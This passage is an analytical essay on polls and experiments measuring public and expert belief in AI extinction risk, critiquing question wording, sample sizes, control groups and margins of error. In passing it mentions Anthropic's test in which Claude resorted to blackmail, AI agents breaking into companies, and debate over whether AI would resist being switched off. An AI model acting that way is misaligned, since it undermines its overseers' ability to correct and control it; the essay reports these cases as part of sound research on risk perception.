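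This result suits the institute, which is itself a nonprofit that campaigns on AI. But the full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), also found that one in five adults trusted nobody. That share rose to 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so campaigners can't assume that worried people will trust them.

Bryson Gillette also tested people on what AI can already do. The 15% with the lowest scores trusted AI companies' executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers, and their most common choice for who should decide whether to build advanced AI was the companies. Among the 24% with the highest scores, about a quarter trusted no one. People who know the least about AI may therefore be the most likely to believe an executive's reassurance, though they are the least able to check it.

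By the end of September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll, found that 45% had no trust in them, 29% had little, 21% had some and 3% had a lot.

The polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought these leaders genuinely believed their warnings, while only 26% thought they were trying to make their products look more powerful or important.

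The two results are compatible, because a person might believe that Sam Altman is honestly frightened of AI and distrust him because he keeps building it anyway. People also tend to believe statements that seem to count against the speaker, such as a car maker's warning that his brakes might fail.

Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, concluded from the Politico poll that the public was "buying what AI leaders are saying". The question about sincerity doesn't show that, because people can think AI leaders are sincere without believing their warnings.

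### Whether the warnings are marketing

People who call the warnings marketing point out that the companies keep building the technology they describe as deadly. They add that its fearsome reputation may attract investors, including buyers for the shares Anthropic was preparing to sell. Strict safety rules might also help large companies if smaller rivals, or people who give their models away, could not afford to follow them.

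Ball's version of the charge is more interesting because it doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He thinks technology companies have cultivated a myth of "super-smart men" whose creations the rest of us cannot understand. Talk of extinction flatters these men because it implies that only a genius could make something so dangerous, and Ball thinks they have come to believe the myth. He also quotes Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. If reporters treat people in the industry as the only experts, the public will hear from those who promise wonders and those who fear doom, but rarely from anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming. Politico's question could not detect this kind of influence, because someone who believes the myth would count as sincere.

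The charge doesn't fit well with the argument's history, some of which Ball recounts. The industry may have spread the story, but it can't have invented it. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and Hawking and Yudkowsky were already giving similar warnings.

The charge that the warning is marketing also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell, such as Bengio and Hinton, repeat it. Warnings can also hurt a company by inviting regulation, as Trump noticed. VandeHei and Allen report that AI developers spend their nights and weekends discussing whether the technology will cure cancer or destroy humankind, and regard this as "a clear reality, not hype". Private conversations are better evidence of sincerity than press releases because the speakers have no customer to impress. But colleagues can also talk one another into a belief, as Ball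 suspects they have.

This evidence suggests that many of the people giving the warnings are sincere, though some of their employers may profit from the warnings. A private message in which an executive laughed at the danger would be much stronger evidence of a marketing campaign than anything these critics cite. Even that would not refute the argument, because a salesman can exploit a real danger. Marian would still have to examine the reasons, though she had hoped to judge the speaker instead.

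### How expert disagreement looks from outside

Someone who asks what most experts think will find that they disagree widely. Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, mentions one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99% and another, Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Experts agree more about current systems. Scribner reports that they generally don't think today's chatbots are plotting to end the world, and that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of making humanity lose control.

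For years, the most widely quoted evidence was a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Kestin and Soares note that the survey asked about extinction in several ways, which probably explains the range.

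In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, says he declined to take the survey because many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. He was one of about 20,000 people invited. If others declined for the same reason, the survey would have missed many of the least worried researchers. Its results are also now mostly of historical interest, because researchers answered three years before AI agents began breaking into other companies.

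An April 2026 *Nature* article on whether warnings of doom were realistic used a very different survey. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed replies from 4,260 of them. They thought that asking for probabilities hid researchers' uncertainty, so they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% fell under existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs.

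The 3.4% for existential risk depends partly on how narrow the survey's categories were. Alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. Together with existential risk, they make up at most 10.4% of answers, about the same share as malicious use, although not all of them concern extinction. Combining categories also raises the share for misuse, since nearly a quarter of answers mentioned some kind of misuse or overuse. Researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, so the results are older than the publication date suggests.

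In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the same team, answers her headline's question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey doesn't support that answer, because it asked for each person's greatest worry, and people can worry about extinction while worrying more about something else. Asking whether people take a risk seriously can give very different results from asking what worries them most. About 40% of the Harvard students surveyed wanted extinction risk to be a global priority, but when asked for their biggest concerns about AI, nine mentioned extinction and 44 mentioned lost jobs.

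Field's survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, produced a third impression:

| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers in 2023 | How likely is extinction or permanent disempowerment? | Median 5% |
| 3,718 AI researchers in 2024 | What one thing worries you most? | 3.4% named existential risk |
| 111 AI experts in Field's survey | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

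The three reports don't necessarily contradict each other, because one researcher could have given all the majority answers. She might think extinction 5% likely, want her colleagues to take it seriously, and worry most about faked videos because people are already making them. Field's results alone could support opposite headlines, since 43% of his experts agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Because 77% agreed with the other statement, about a fifth or more must have agreed with both.

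Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could switch off if it misbehaved. Others saw it as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well. Among those who knew little about research on supervising AI systems more capable than people, 41% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew more.

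The worried experts may have studied the subject because they were already worried, so having studied it doesn't prove them right. Most of the safety researchers in Field's small sample came from the fellowship programme that supported his survey. In all three surveys, most of the people invited did not reply. On average, specialists in AI's dangers are far more worried than experts in AI generally, so someone who wants to follow the experts must decide which group to ask.

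## What experiments find when people are shown the argument

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested ten arguments for AI risk on members of the American public. The argument that experts are worried about extinction, which campaigners often use, did worst.

Some researchers have asked people to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction before and after reading the argument. Others have done much the same with articles, videos and a lecture, and most found that people thought extinction somewhat more likely afterwards. The size of the increase depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question and whether they had a comparison group.

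### Ten arguments and a decoy

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes how Grace and Young polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

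In the first round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace eventually attributed the drop to the counterarguments printed under each argument, because estimates rose overall in rounds without them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

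The evidence that counterarguments make the argument less persuasive is suggestive at best. Only 40 people took part in the first round, and participants were not randomly assigned to see counterarguments. Campaigners should still take the possibility seriously, because most people will sooner or later hear the other side. One reader of the results suggested printing a reply under each counterargument, which might cancel the effect.

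The first round also shows what can go wrong with a *one-sided test*, which looks for a change only in the direction the researcher expects. By chance alone, there would be a 99.8% probability of at least as many rises as the study found among the 28 people who changed their answers in that round. Someone testing only for a rise would therefore report that the arguments had no detectable effect. A two-sided test, which looks for a change in either direction, gives a probability of about 1.3%, which is good evidence that the arguments backfired and estimates fell.

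Grace and Young included a decoy, which they introduced like the others as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It said only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, and only two of the real arguments did worse at raising estimates. Some of the changes in estimates in studies like this may therefore have little to do with the argument, since people asked the same question twice may guess that their answer is supposed to change. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

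The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because AI makes catastrophic tools easier to obtain or because events move too fast. Arguments about a new and more capable kind of agent, which are closer to the extinction-risk argument, ranked lower.

The argument from expert opinion may have failed because of the probability it cited. Participants read that experts gave extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%, but their own estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. As one commenter pointed out, many people who took the experts seriously therefore had a reason to lower their estimates. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could reassure some people in the same way.

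The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Those who chose from buttons gave much lower initial estimates, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look normal. Grace converted each button's range to a single number using something like the geometric mean, so 5–25% counted as about 11% instead of the midpoint, 15%. That difference is larger than the average effect of the arguments.

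### Articles and videos from the news

Grace and Young wrote their own short arguments, while the Existential Risk Observatory used material people might actually come across, such as a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's warning and Vox's 500-word explanation of the danger. Its *Paper Summary* reports ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands in December 2022. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos had a larger effect than articles.

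The researchers also asked people to list three events that could cause human extinction. On average, 40% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up, which the researchers counted as a success. But a person who has just watched a video about AI will naturally think of AI when asked to list dangers, whether or not the video persuaded them.

The scoring is one-sided because the researchers recorded anyone who moved AI down the list, or lowered their percentage, as showing no effect. If they had scored AI Impacts' first round this way, they would have reported that 18% of people became more aware of the danger and counted the 21 people who became less worried as showing no effect. The rise in the average estimate is better evidence because the average includes the estimates that fell.

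In April 2023 the group tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again 50 for each. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x risk in the news* reports that every item raised the average estimate, from about 4 points for a Fox News article and a *TIME* article to 11 points for Yudkowsky's *TIME* article. The group's founder, Otto Barten, had written the other *TIME* article with Roman Yampolskiy. Concern also rose, by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

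The researchers suggest that trusted outlets persuade people more. Over 80% of participants had some trust in *TIME*, CNN, CNBC and *The Economist*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. Trust can't be the whole explanation, because Yudkowsky's and Barten's articles appeared in the same magazine but their effects differed by 7 points. With only 50 people per item, large changes in a few people's answers can also affect how the items rank. For example, the Fox News video raised the average by about 8 points but was among the items that moved the median least.

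### Fear, hope and self-reported change

Neither of the Observatory's tests had a control group, meaning similar people who answer the questions without seeing the material. Johanna, who posted the results of her Oxford master's dissertation under her first name, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All the articles said that future AI might cause a catastrophe because people misused it or lost control of it. One was frightening throughout, one stressed promising work to reduce the danger, and one moved from fear to hope.

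The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk of extinction the most. Of those who read it, 9% rated the risk 7 out of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. Its readers were also a third as likely as the control group to rate the risk 1. The article might have raised ratings more if readers had found it as credible as the others.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted nonetheless concluded that hope works better for this purpose. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most, which gives campaigners who want a halt some reason to frighten people. Campaigners for a regulator might do just as well with a more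 hopeful message that people find easier to believe.

A representative of the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that Johanna wrote only one article for each tone, so something in the text other than tone could explain the differences. Johanna also drew some conclusions from the emotions readers reported. For example, people who felt afraid were more likely to support a pause, but they may have been more inclined to support one before reading. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Still, because she assigned participants at random, her evidence that the articles changed people's answers is much stronger than a before-and-after comparison would be.

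Saying the danger is close may not be enough to frighten people. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which Americans who read that AI would threaten jobs very soon were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got much more dramatic results from a much weaker design. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study in which 100 people each read one of four short texts, spending an average of three minutes on the whole survey. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

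Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern, but not what they had believed beforehand. He offered three ways to say "more", one to say "no change" and one to say "less". Participants who wanted to be helpful would know to choose "more", and 20 of the 100 were his friends and family. When AI Impacts asked people for a number before and after reading, most gave the same answer both times. Wilson calls it a definitive finding that short texts can change people's concern, but his study mainly shows that people will report a change when asked.

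He scored the answers from −1 for "less concerned" to 3 for "much more concerned". A story about gradually losing control of AI averaged 1.88, the views of experts 1.52, an analogy about an eight-year-old 1.36, and an explanation of literal-minded goals and instrumental convergence 1.24. With 25 readers for each text, differences of this size could easily arise by chance, so the scores are weak evidence that explaining the argument itself raises concern less than the other texts do. The ranking also differs from the one in Grace and Young's poll, where the experts' views came last.

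### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Kestin raised several counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

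Kestin and Soares matched the before and after surveys of 89 of the about 180 people who came. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 kept it the same. Average confidence in these answers also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

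People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares counted each answer as the midpoint of its range:

| Range chosen | Counted as |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | 30% |
| 40–60% | 50% |
| 60–80% | 70% |
| 80–95% | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | 97.5% |

If one person moves from 40–60% to 60–80%, that counts as a 20-point increase and raises the average for the 89 people by 20 ÷ 89, or about 0.22 points. A move from "under 5%" to 5–20% adds only half as much. The first person might have gone only from 59% to 61%, while someone who went from 41% to 59% would count as unchanged.

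The average rose by 6.4 points, which amounts to about 570 points across the audience. Moving up one range adds at most 20 points, so 29 such moves would add at most 580. The 6 people who went down took away at least 60 points, leaving a net rise of at most 520. At least one person must therefore have moved up two ranges or more.

The median rose from 50% to 70%, which makes the change look much larger than the rise of 6.4 points does. The median is the middle person's answer, and here it could only be one of the seven midpoints. It jumped by a whole range even though 54 of the 89 people did not change their answers.

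Kestin and Soares used one-sided tests, but a two-sided test on the 29 rises and 6 falls also shows a clear increase. It is much less certain that the talk caused all of it, or that it would have the same effect on other people. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Another 40 people took only the first survey. If some of them left early because they were unimpressed, the average rise is too high.

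People may also have wanted to please the speaker, who was still in the room. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but can't remove it. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper, and they acknowledge most of these problems.

A control group would have helped. For example, if more people had wanted to attend than the hall could hold, Kestin and Soares could have assigned seats by lottery and sent both surveys to the people who missed out. Those people would have been just as interested in the subject, and any change in their answers could not have come from the talk.

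### What a comparison group can reveal

An experiment from the same year shows that before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave some Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages. It contained extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. The analysis includes 97 of these readers.

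The researchers measured fear of losing control by asking people how much they agreed with various statements. After reading, the Doomsday group agreed less, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Someone who saw only that figure would think the warnings had done nothing or had even reassured people.

This is probably because the researchers used different statements each time, to avoid repeating themselves. Before reading, people judged statements that were easy to agree with, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. Afterwards they judged harder ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell by much more, between 0.29 and 0.75 points, among participants who read neutral articles about chatbots or about the software that recommends films and products. Compared with this group, the Doomsday readers ended up more worried about losing control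 than their own before-and-after answers suggest.

Hou and colleagues did not compare the Doomsday readers with the others in this way, and they call the result on control inconclusive. Their evidence on opinions of AI's overall effect on society is clearer because they asked the same question both times. Doomsday readers' opinion of that effect fell by 0.40 points, while the other groups' opinion rose slightly. Doomsday readers also lost confidence that testing could make AI safe.

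The study mainly compared two ways of writing about AI: describing a system as thinking and deciding, or describing it as a tool people use. The choice made little difference to readers' views, at least after a single session. What readers are told about the danger seems to matter much more than whether the wording makes the machine sound human.

### Newcomers and experts

At Harvard, people who said they had known little about the subject moved furthest:

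| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

This is what we would expect if the talk gave newcomers reasons they had never heard. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers' estimates didn't rise more simply because they began lower. The fall among experts is much weaker evidence because it comes from only two people. If each expert's estimate was equally likely to rise or fall, both would fall a quarter of the time.

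However, Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event. People who were surprised by the talk might have underrated how much they knew beforehand, and people who heard nothing new might have overrated it. This could produce some of the pattern even if familiarity made no difference. Asking before the event would have avoided the problem.

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, included an experiment with similar results. Field randomly gave each expert one of four texts and asked about their beliefs before and after they read it. The texts were an account of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a well-known warning by Bill Joy about other technologies, and, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that did not mention extinction.

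The experts became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and it was similar whichever text they read. Only 87 of them reached the questions after the reading, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. People who have thought about a subject for years may also have good reasons not to change their minds after reading a few pages.

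Research on other distant dangers also suggests that people who know little about a subject are easier to persuade. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write a story with an AI system about how a danger might affect their own lives. In an experiment on cuts to science funding, this raised support for funding by about a third of a standard deviation among people who knew little about the subject, compared with reading an ordinary story, but hardly changed support among those who knew more.

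In a second experiment, on cyberattacks against satellites, the evidence that newcomers moved further was clear only when the researchers compared the story writers with people who wrote about an unrelated topic. Both experiments made the danger feel closer to people's own lives by almost the same amount, but views on policy changed far more in the satellite experiment than in the science one. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test AI risk, but their results are a reason not to assume that people who find extinction easier to imagine will support any particular law.

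### How large the effects are, and how long they last

It makes sense to compare the size of the effects only where people gave a probability before and after. Even then, the questions differ:

| Study | What people estimated | Rise in the average |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, main round | Extinction or substantial disempowerment, if humanity develops very advanced AI | 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI within a century | 6.8 points |
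| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | Extinction caused by AI within a century | About 4 to 11 points, depending on the item |
| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies carry on largely unimpeded | 6.4 points |

The only one of these studies with a decoy found the smallest rise, but its texts were also very short. The Harvard audience spent about an hour on the argument, and their views shifted no more than those of people who had watched a video or read an article. Many in the audience already knew the argument, and their average started at about 50%, so this result doesn't show that the extra time had no effect.

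Changing the scale can also change the result within a single study. In their last experiment, Hoes and Gilardi found a clear rise in people's ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm on a scale of 1 to 5, but on a scale of 1 to 10 the rise was proportionally smaller and no longer clear. Message rankings such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues can't be included in the comparison because they don't measure changes in belief.

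None of these researchers reports asking the same people again weeks later. The Existential Risk Observatory wrote in its 2022 summary that about half of such effects tend to last, but it took this from earlier research and did not test it. The two published tests can't support the founder's later claim that people who changed their minds did not change them back, because both ended once people had answered the questions after the article or video.

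Some effects probably fade quickly. A person who gives a higher estimate of the risk minutes after watching a frightening video may simply have the video in mind, and may have forgotten both a month later. Other effects could grow if someone who has just understood why an AI might resist its makers starts to notice news stories that fit the argument. Canvassers' conversations about prejudice had small effects that lasted, but those conversations were one-on-one and about a subject the listener already knew.

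A follow-up would need a control group even more than the original studies did. Someone who read an article in August 2026 and answered again in late September would have heard about Coxon's resignation in the meantime, and that news alone could explain a rise in their estimate. The Harvard participants would be hard to find again because their survey was anonymous. Most of these researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and those people would be much easier to find again. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 participants there.

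## How many people believe it, and how question wording changes the answer

The articles, videos and talks in these experiments moved average estimates by a few points, but the results of polls that simply ask the public about extinction differ by far more. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 4% of American adults thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. That spring, YouGov found that 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race. Opinion can't have changed that much in a few weeks, so nearly all of the gap must come from the questions.

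By September 2026 the highest figure had reached 73%. Campaigners and sceptics can each quote a respectable poll, and readers can't judge between them without knowing what the pollsters asked.

### One opinion, five answers

The same person can seem worried or unworried about extinction from AI depending on what a pollster asks. Suppose Marian puts the chance at 5% and is very worried about it. Asked to name three things that might wipe out humanity, she says nuclear war, climate change and a new virus, and she picks nuclear war as the most likely cause. When asked how likely AI is to cause extinction, she answers "not very likely". But when asked how large the risk is, she says it is at least moderate, because a 5% chance of everyone dying seems to her at least a moderate risk. If the pollster asks how concerned she is, she says "very".

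Three of these polls would make Marian look unconvinced and two would make her look alarmed, although she never changed her mind.

Real polls differ in much the same way. Rethink Priorities asked British adults to name causes of extinction without prompting, while YouGov (2025) gave Americans a list to choose from. YouGov (2026) and the Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans about their concern. In a poll for Politico, reported by The Express Tribune, Public First asked about the size of the risk. Yahoo and YouGov asked whether AI was likely to destroy humanity. In the table, quotation marks show words taken from the question or the published account of it.

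| Task | Wording | Pollster, date and sample | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name three causes | Things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity" in the next 100 years | Rethink Priorities, July–August 2024, 1,452 British adults | 9% named it |
| Choose up to three from a list | The "most likely to cause human extinction" | YouGov, August 2025, 1,128 American adults | 16% chose it |
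| Choose one from a list | The most likely cause of human extinction | Rethink Priorities, April 2023, 2,444 American adults | 4% chose it |
| Rate likelihood | How likely AI is to cause extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | Rethink Priorities, same survey | 9% and 22% said at least moderately likely |
| Rate likelihood | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | Yahoo and YouGov, late 2025, American adults | 53% said likely |
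| Rate size of risk | The risk that advanced AI "could destroy humanity" | Public First, in The Express Tribune, September 2026, 2,064 American adults | 63% said at least moderate |
| Rate concern | That AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | YouGov, March–April 2026, 1,099 American adults | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rate concern | That future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026, American adults | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

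People are least likely to name AI as a threat when a survey limits how many dangers they can choose. Questions about AI alone produce much higher figures, because people can call it a serious risk without deciding whether nuclear war is a worse one.

### Why chance can't explain the spread

A poll questions only a small part of the population, so its result would vary a little if the pollster drew another sample. The margin of error measures this variation. For a percentage *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it is:

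Margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

YouGov surveyed 1,099 people in spring 2026. The margin of error at 95% confidence is largest for an answer chosen by 50% of respondents, where it is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 1,099), or about 3.0 percentage points.

That margin is a little too small, because YouGov weights some people's answers more than others' to make the sample resemble the country. One person's answers counted a twentieth as much as the average respondent's, and another's counted five times as much. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, so the usual correction multiplies the margin by √(1 + *s*²), where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. Here *s* is 0.809, which multiplies the margin by about 1.29 and raises it to 3.8 points, the figure YouGov publishes.

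The 45% who were concerned could therefore easily have been 41% or 49%, but hardly 63% and certainly not 73%. The formula accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled. YouGov's respondents had signed up to take surveys, and if such people think differently about AI from everyone else, the margin of error doesn't include that difference.

### What each wording asks for

People are more likely to pick AI as a possible cause of human extinction when they see it on a list. When YouGov offered Britons a list of causes in 2023, 17% chose AI, almost twice the 9% who named it unprompted a year later. The list's effect may be larger than this difference, because most people in the unprompted survey gave three answers, while those with a list seem to have chosen about two. Rethink Priorities suggests that some people may never have thought of AI as a danger to humanity but find the idea plausible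 once they see it, while others may have thought of it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly. A campaigner would need to tell the first group about the danger and show the second that other people take it seriously.

Answers to likelihood questions depend heavily on the deadline. In spring 2023 YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, without giving a deadline, and 44% chose "very likely" or "somewhat likely". Some of them could have been thinking of the distant future. A few weeks later Rethink Priorities set deadlines of 10 and 50 years, and the share fell to 9% and 22%. Its scale also included "slightly likely", which people who saw only a small risk could choose instead of "somewhat likely". The deadline can't be the only factor, because The Argument's June 2026 poll, which Jain presented, found that 27% of voters called extinction likely, about half the figure from Yahoo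 and YouGov.

Asking for a number avoids vague words, but a journalist could then accurately report very different figures as the typical view. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%.

YouGov asked how "concerned" people were about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities points out that respondents might take this to mean how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Nearly everyone who thinks the question is about how bad extinction would be will say they are very concerned, even if they think it will never happen. Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI. Only 28% worried a fair amount or more, and fewer than 10% worried a lot.

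Quinnipiac's wording makes it even easier to express concern. YouGov asked about AI that *will* cause the end of the human race, whereas Quinnipiac asked about AI that *could potentially threaten* survival, and a threat can pass without killing anyone. Many respondents may also have been thinking of human attackers. In the same survey, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. The 73% therefore includes people who fear terrorists using AI and have never heard the extinction-risk argument.

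The two pollsters also treated undecided people differently. YouGov offered "not sure" as an answer, and 18% chose it. In Quinnipiac's results, only about 2% were neither concerned nor unconcerned. If YouGov's undecided people had split like everyone else, its 45% would have become about 55%. The remaining 18-point gap between the polls must come from the wording, the different ways the pollsters find people, or the five months of news between the two surveys.

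A question can also fail to bring the danger to mind. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41% of 2,177 Americans surveyed in February and March 2026 were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI and nuclear weapons are both technologies, so at least as many people should fear extinction from a technology as from either one. But a month later 45% were concerned about AI, a difference small enough to be chance, and in 2023 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity. Most people evidently react to the words in the question without thinking of every technology that might kill them.

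### Polite answers and instant opinions

Some people agree with whatever a pollster suggests, because they want to be helpful or to finish quickly. This happens most when questions ask whether people agree with a statement. But when Rethink Priorities tested the one-sentence statement on extinction risk, changing "agree" to "support" made almost no difference, so this tendency probably wasn't the main reason for the high figures.

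Questions about concern also make it easy for respondents to agree that whatever threat the pollster names is worrying. In YouGov's 2023 survey, which asked about nine ways humanity might end, 37% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an asteroid. Toby Ord estimates the risk from an asteroid or comet at one in a million over the next century. Concern about such an unlikely threat makes the 46% for AI look like weaker evidence of serious worry. Still, respondents did distinguish between threats, and AI raised far more concern than those at the bottom of the list.

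Some people have no opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction until someone asks for one. Rethink Priorities calls their answers "pseudo-opinions" and warned that its own survey might contain some, because the subject was complicated and probably new to most people. In August 2025, 40% of Americans told YouGov that they understood the issues around AI "not very much" or "not at all". Nearly all adults can still choose an answer to a question about AI and extinction.

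When people form an opinion about AI in a few seconds, a single phrase can change their answer. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans whether AI would do more good or harm, and 9% expected more good. When Rethink Priorities asked a similar question three months later, 48% did. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine a hostile robot. It also surveyed only 805 people and offered fewer possible answers. Rethink Priorities could not tell which difference mattered most, but the 39-point gap suggests that many people had no settled view.

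A few answers are probably jokes or mistakes. YouGov's list of causes of extinction included a zombie apocalypse, and 3% of Americans chose it. That casts some doubt on any result of a few percent, including the 4% who said AI was the most likely cause, although that question allowed only one answer.

People may also hide what they think. To check for this, Rethink Priorities asked its respondents to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. People who are embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some believers may have kept quiet, or people may be bad at guessing what others think.

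### Polls that campaigners pay for

An organisation that wants AI regulation can pay for a poll, choose wording that favours its position, and publish the results only if it likes them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, released its poll on the day it launched a statement asking for much the same thing. Reactions to a persuasive script, such as the one Engagious gave its focus groups, can't show what the public believed beforehand.

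A poll can be informative even if its sponsor has an interest in the result, but the wording of its questions is worth checking. Rethink Priorities does research for organisations and donors, some of whom want to reduce the risk from AI, yet it published some of the lowest figures for belief that AI could cause human extinction. It also found 51% support for the pause proposed in 2023, while YouGov found between 58% and 61%. In one version of its question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the open letter calling for the pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that others disagreed.

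Pollsters with no cause to promote can also influence answers through the order of their questions. YouGov's extinction question in spring 2026 was the last of the 30 it published from that survey, which included another 55 it did not publish. It came after questions about deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and AI making decisions about deadly force. Someone who has just spent several minutes thinking about these subjects may be more worried than usual.

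News sites have their own reasons to prefer a frightening result. Landymore put the word "terrified" in his headline about the Politico poll. That poll, conducted by Public First, found that 17% of Americans thought AI almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% thought the risk significant and 26% thought it moderate. Together these groups make up 63%, but without the "moderate" group the total falls to 37%. The answers also didn't measure how frightened people were. In YouGov's survey that spring, people could choose any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 23% chose "scared".

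### Three flat years, then a split

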